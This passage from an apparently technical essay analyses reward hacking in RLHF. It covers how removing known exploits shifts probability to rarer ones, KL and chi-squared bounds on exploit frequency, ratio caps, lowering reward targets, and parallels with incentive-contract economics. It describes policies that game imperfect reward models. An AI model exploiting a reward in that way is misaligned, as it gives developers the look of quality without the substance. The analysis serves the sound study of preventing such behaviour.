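Suppose a round removes an exploit that makes up a share s of current outputs. The new distribution gives those outputs no probability, so its KL divergence from the old one is at least −log(1 − s), which is at least s. By the Pythagorean relation for convex sets, the divergence from p grows by at least that amount. If some exploit-free distribution meets the reward target at a divergence of K from p, the search never exceeds K. A search that starts at a divergence of K₀ can therefore remove at most (K − K₀)/s exploits that each make up a share of s or more when removed.

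In the example, the only way to reach a mean reward of 1 without an exploit is to give a good answer every time, which takes log(1/0.08) = 2.53 nats. It follows that at most 147 rounds can remove an exploit with a share of 1% or more, though 13 are enough.

No honest answer earns more than 1 point, so a target of 1.5 requires at least half of the outputs to be exploits, however many kinds the developer removes. Each round of removal makes the policy depend on rarer exploits.

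Even if the search for exploits ends, many may remain. A developer who stops when no single kind exceeds 1% of outputs could be left with a hundred kinds at 0.5% each, which together make up half of all outputs.

### Infinitely many constraints

Chaintron and colleagues describe the limiting case. Suppose there is a constraint for every t in some index set, and constraint t caps the average of a statistic g_t. The closest distribution is then

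q(y) = p(y) · exp( −∫ g_t(y) λ(dt) ) / Z

where λ spreads a finite total weight over the constraints and gives weight only to binding ones. The theorem requires an index set that is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and statistics that vary continuously with t. Some distribution with finite divergence from p must also satisfy every cap with room to spare.

For example, a developer could cap the average number of tokens beyond t, for every t from zero to the maximum length. The exponent is then a penalty that rises with length at a constant or increasing rate, and the solution determines its exact shape. But the penalty still depends only on length, so two answers of the same length keep their relative odds, and even infinitely many constraints can miss an exploit if they all measure the same thing.

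The endless list of exploits can break the third condition. If the developer caps each exploit at its share under p, the caps shrink towards zero along the list, and so does the room to spare. A fixed cap of 0.1% on every exploit avoids this. The shares cannot add up to more than 100%, so at most 1,000 such caps can bind at once, but those 1,000 exploits could together make up all of the model's output.

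### What does a KL limit guarantee?

A limit on KL divergence applies to every exploit, including unknown ones. Take any class of outputs with probability e under p and s under q. Sorting outputs into this class and the rest can only lower the divergence, so

KL(q‖p) ≥ s · log(s/e) + (1 − s) · log( (1 − s)/(1 − e) )

The right-hand side equals s · log(1/e), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability s. That entropy is at most log 2. If the divergence is at most D, it follows that

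s ≤ (D + log 2) / log(1/e)

For a class with a probability of one in a million, the bound is about 19% at 2 nats and 77% at 10 nats. The exact maximums are 17.9% and 76.3%, so the simple formula overestimates them only slightly.

The protection is weak because the required divergence grows only logarithmically as an exploit gets rarer. By the approximation s · log(s/e) from Kwa and colleagues, raising a one-in-a-million exploit to 1% of outputs takes only about 0.09 nats. The class can also include every exploit that nobody has found. If these together make up 1% of p's outputs, 2 nats are enough to raise them to 58%. With many prompts, D and s are averages over the prompts, so an exploit can take over completely on a few of them.

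The bound limits how often a policy uses an exploit, but not how severe the exploit is. Kwa and colleagues describe a policy that can adjust the quality of its answers and the frequency and severity of its exploits. Under a KL cap, this policy can still gain reward through more severe exploits, and Kwa and colleagues expect answer quality to fall before exploit frequency does.

Adding constraints at an unchanged reward target weakens the guarantee, because it forces the policy further from p. In the table, ten rounds of removal raise the divergence from 1.05 to 2.43 nats and the bound on any other one-in-a-million class from 13% to 23%. If the developer instead fixes the divergence and lets the reward fall, the bound stays the same.

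### Capping the probability ratio

A stricter limit caps the ratio q(y)/p(y) at some number C for every output. A class with probability e under p can then reach at most C · e. This is a very long list of average constraints, one per output, and the closest distribution that also meets a reward target is

q(y) = p(y) · min( C, exp(λ·r(y))/Z )

where Z makes the probabilities add to one.

A *chi-squared* penalty limits the average of the ratio q(y)/p(y) under q, instead of its maximum. If this average is at most C, a class with probability e under p can have probability at most √(C·e) under q. This is because the average equals the sum of q(y)²/p(y), and a class with probability s under q contributes at least s²/e to that sum.

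The next table compares the limits at equal strength. Each is just loose enough to allow a filter that keeps 1% of p's outputs.

| Probability of the exploit under p | KL divergence at most 4.6 nats | Average ratio at most 100 | Every ratio at most 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 77% | 32% | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 38% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in a billion | 26% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |

Maximising reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence gives

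q(y) = p(y) · max( 0, (r(y) − ν)/β )

where ν makes the probabilities add to one. Reward now enters linearly instead of exponentially. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, work out how much this matters when rewards lie between 0 and R. Under a KL penalty, the ratio can reach about exp(R/β). With a chi-squared term as well, it stays below roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

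Both methods reduce displacement in the first two-exploit example, where 8% of p's answers are good, 1.5% use exploit A and 0.5% use exploit B. The mean reward is 1 throughout.

| Distribution | Good answers | All exploits | Good answers, A removed | Exploit B, A removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest KL divergence | 23.0% | 38.5% | 37.4% | 31.3% |
| Smallest chi-squared divergence | 50.5% | 24.7% | 80.1% | 10.0% |
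| Smallest KL divergence, every ratio at most 10 | 60.0% | 20.0% | impossible | impossible |

Under the chi-squared solution, removing exploit A raises exploit B's share only from 6.2% to 10.0%. The reward target in the last row becomes impossible to reach because a ratio cap of 10 allows at most 80% good answers and 5% exploit B, which limits the mean reward to 0.9.

Each method multiplies the probability of all outputs with the same reward by the same factor, so neither distinguishes good answers from exploits. Both also favour kinds of answer that are already common under p. If the 1-point answers were a common exploit and the 2-point answers were rare but excellent, the same table would show excellent answers falling from 31.3% to 10.0% and the exploit rising to 80.1%.

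### Evidence on stronger penalties

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* gives an example where the reward model has too little data. The reference policy chooses a safe answer, worth 0.5, half of the time. Two rare answers each have probability 1/(2n), one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the reward model confuses them. All other answers are worth 0. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.072, the KL solution chooses the worthless rare answer about half of the time, while the solution under a pure chi-squared penalty with the same β chooses it 0.4% of the time. A larger β would fix the KL solution here, but the paper constructs a harder case where no β works.

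Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the chi-squared penalty without training. The sampler draws answers from p, estimates ν from their rewards, and accepts each answer with probability proportional to its chi-squared weight. The number of draws grows roughly as R/β, while the same approach with a KL penalty would need about exp(R/β).

They compared this sampler with best-of-N, which is itself a ratio cap because it cannot raise any output's probability more than N-fold. At N = 8,192, that cap is very loose. They tested both methods on school mathematics problems, using a small model, Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to ordinary sampling, while the chi-squared sampler left it about the same (+0.9%, within the margin of error). With the strongest reward model, best-of-N gained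 13.1% and the chi-squared sampler 12.4%. Many differences across their tasks were not statistically significant, and they used the best β for the chi-squared sampler but a fixed N for best-of-N. The stronger penalty seems to help mainly when the reward model is poor.

In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 experiments on heavy-tailed rewards, penalties on large ratios also prevented the late fall in quality seen under a KL penalty. *iADD* (2026) tested an ordinary KL penalty on image-generating models and found that it reduced reward hacking, but the results were worse than those of the paper's own method without the penalty. None of these experiments counted separate exploits before and after, so they show that over-optimisation fell but not where the probability went.

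*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) limits the direction in which training moves the model's parameters, instead of how far they move. It treats reward hacking as drift away from a trusted path through the parameters, and projects each training update back onto that path. This method also requires no list of exploits, but it could not stop an exploit that lies along the trusted path.

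### Lowering the reward target

Lowering the reward target reduces the pressure towards every overrated answer at once. In the first two-exploit example, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cuts exploitation from 38.5% to 15.5%, while good answers fall only from 23.0% to 19.0%. The divergence drops from 1.05 to 0.27 nats, which tightens the bound on rare classes.

An identity in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* explains the large drop. The gain in mean reward equals β times the sum of KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q). Since β is larger when the gain is smaller, the sum of the divergences falls proportionally more than the gain.

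The best target depends on how bad the exploits are. If a good answer is worth 1 and both poor answers and exploits are worth 0, average quality is highest at a target of 1. If an exploit is worth −1, the best target is about 0.24. A developer cannot know how harmful undiscovered exploits are, so choosing the target requires an independent measure of quality, as it did for the proxy points of Moskovitz and colleagues.

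When a developer removes an exploit, a natural choice is to lower the target by the reward the exploit supplied. Exploit A supplied 0.58 of the mean reward of 1, so removing it lowers the target to 0.42. B then falls from 9.6% to 7.7% instead of tripling, and good answers rise from 23.0% to 26.8%. In the second example, where A earned 4 points, the same rule lowers B from 3.7% to 3.3%.

### Correcting the reward

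Correcting the reward model has a similar advantage, because an overrated answer no longer counts towards the target. Xu and colleagues do this without identifying specific exploits, by lowering the scores of winning answers unless human comparisons support them. They prove that best-of-n with the adjusted reward does about as well as best-of-n with any other reward model of the same class, provided the comparison data cover the answers selected with the other model. Outside the data, the method tends to lower the scores of excellent answers as well as exploits. On summarisation, a policy trained on the adjusted reward without a KL penalty generally matched or beat policies trained with DPO and with the chi-squared method from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*.

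### Paying for only the measured tasks

Economists studied a similar problem long before RLHF. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Their leading example is paying teachers by test scores, which could draw effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

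With one measured and one unmeasured task, the best rate of pay for the measured task, for a worker who does not mind risk, is

α = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the amount by which effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. If the tasks compete for effort, C₁₂ is positive and the best rate is lower, and can be negative. Risk aversion brings the rate closer to zero when the measurement is noisy.

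Their first proposition gives a case where the best contract has no incentive pay. A builder divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and care and courtesy, which the homeowner can't. The burden on the builder depends only on total attention, the builder will do some work for a fixed wage, and the job is worthless without any care. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all attention away from care, so the homeowner should pay a fixed wage.

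For normally distributed scores, the formula carries over exactly to tilting. Suppose reward and some unmeasured quality each have variance 1 under p, with correlation ρ. The developer values a unit of reward at 1 and a unit of the unmeasured quality at b, and counts each nat of divergence as a cost of κ. A tilt with multiplier λ raises mean reward by λ and the unmeasured quality by ρλ, and its divergence is λ²/2. The best multiplier is therefore

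λ = (1 + b·ρ)/κ

This is the pay formula with KL divergence in place of the cost of effort, since −C₁₂/C₂₂ equals ρ and the rate of pay is κλ. With ρ = −0.5 and b = 1, the best multiplier is half what it would be if the unmeasured quality didn't matter. At b = 2 it is zero, so the developer should not train on the reward at all.

The builder's case applies less well to tilting. It depends on any bonus, however small, reducing attention to care to zero, whereas a tilt with a small multiplier changes every average only slightly. Two qualities of a text also need not compete the way tasks compete for a worker's time. If the measured and unmeasured qualities are positively correlated under p, the best multiplier is higher than it would be without the unmeasured quality. The tilt also has no counterpart to the worker's risk aversion.

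Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that employers should restrict outside activities most when the main work is hard to measure. In their words, "Constraints are substitutes for performance incentives". Protecting the evaluation code in a programming environment is such a restriction, because it removes an option without requiring a more accurate reward.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that rewards, like contracts, are routinely incomplete because specifying them fully is impossible or impractical. It concludes that designers should plan for a lasting gap between the reward and what people want, instead of treating every gap as a mistake to correct.

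### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a harsher result. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. If an AI system maximises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes and settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

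Their main theorem also assumes that the set of feasible states above any given level of utility is closed and bounded, so a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Optimising the proxy then eventually brings utility below any chosen level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds even if the proxy omits only one attribute. In their example of a recommendation system, the designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Total utility eventually fell below its starting value whichever two of these the proxy included.

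Adding constraints to a tilt one at a time resembles adding attributes to the proxy, and the last omitted one can still cause harm. But the theorem assumes optimisation without limit, while a tilt with a finite multiplier stays a finite distance D from p. If an output can cause harm of at most M, a class with probability e under p can cause an average harm of at most M · (D + log 2)/log(1/e). The theorem's conclusion requires either the harm or the multiplier to grow without limit. It also assumes scarce resources, so that gains in the proxy eventually reduce something omitted. Under a tilt, whether an omitted quality falls or rises depends on its covariance with the reward.

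Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss disappears if the system can hold every omitted attribute constant, because then any gain in the proxy is a real gain. A KL penalty is a rough substitute because it discourages all change, but it does not hold any particular average fixed.

Their other remedy is to keep updating the proxy, with the person including at each step the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. Suppose the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when this helps the proxy. Small enough steps then always increase the person's utility until too many attributes are equally valuable at the margin. Without the efficiency assumption, the best worst-case policy is to switch the system off immediately.

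This is the closest precedent for the loop of finding and capping exploits, but the person in the model knows the true value of every attribute at every step, including those the proxy omits. A developer knows only about the exploits that have appeared in the outputs so far.
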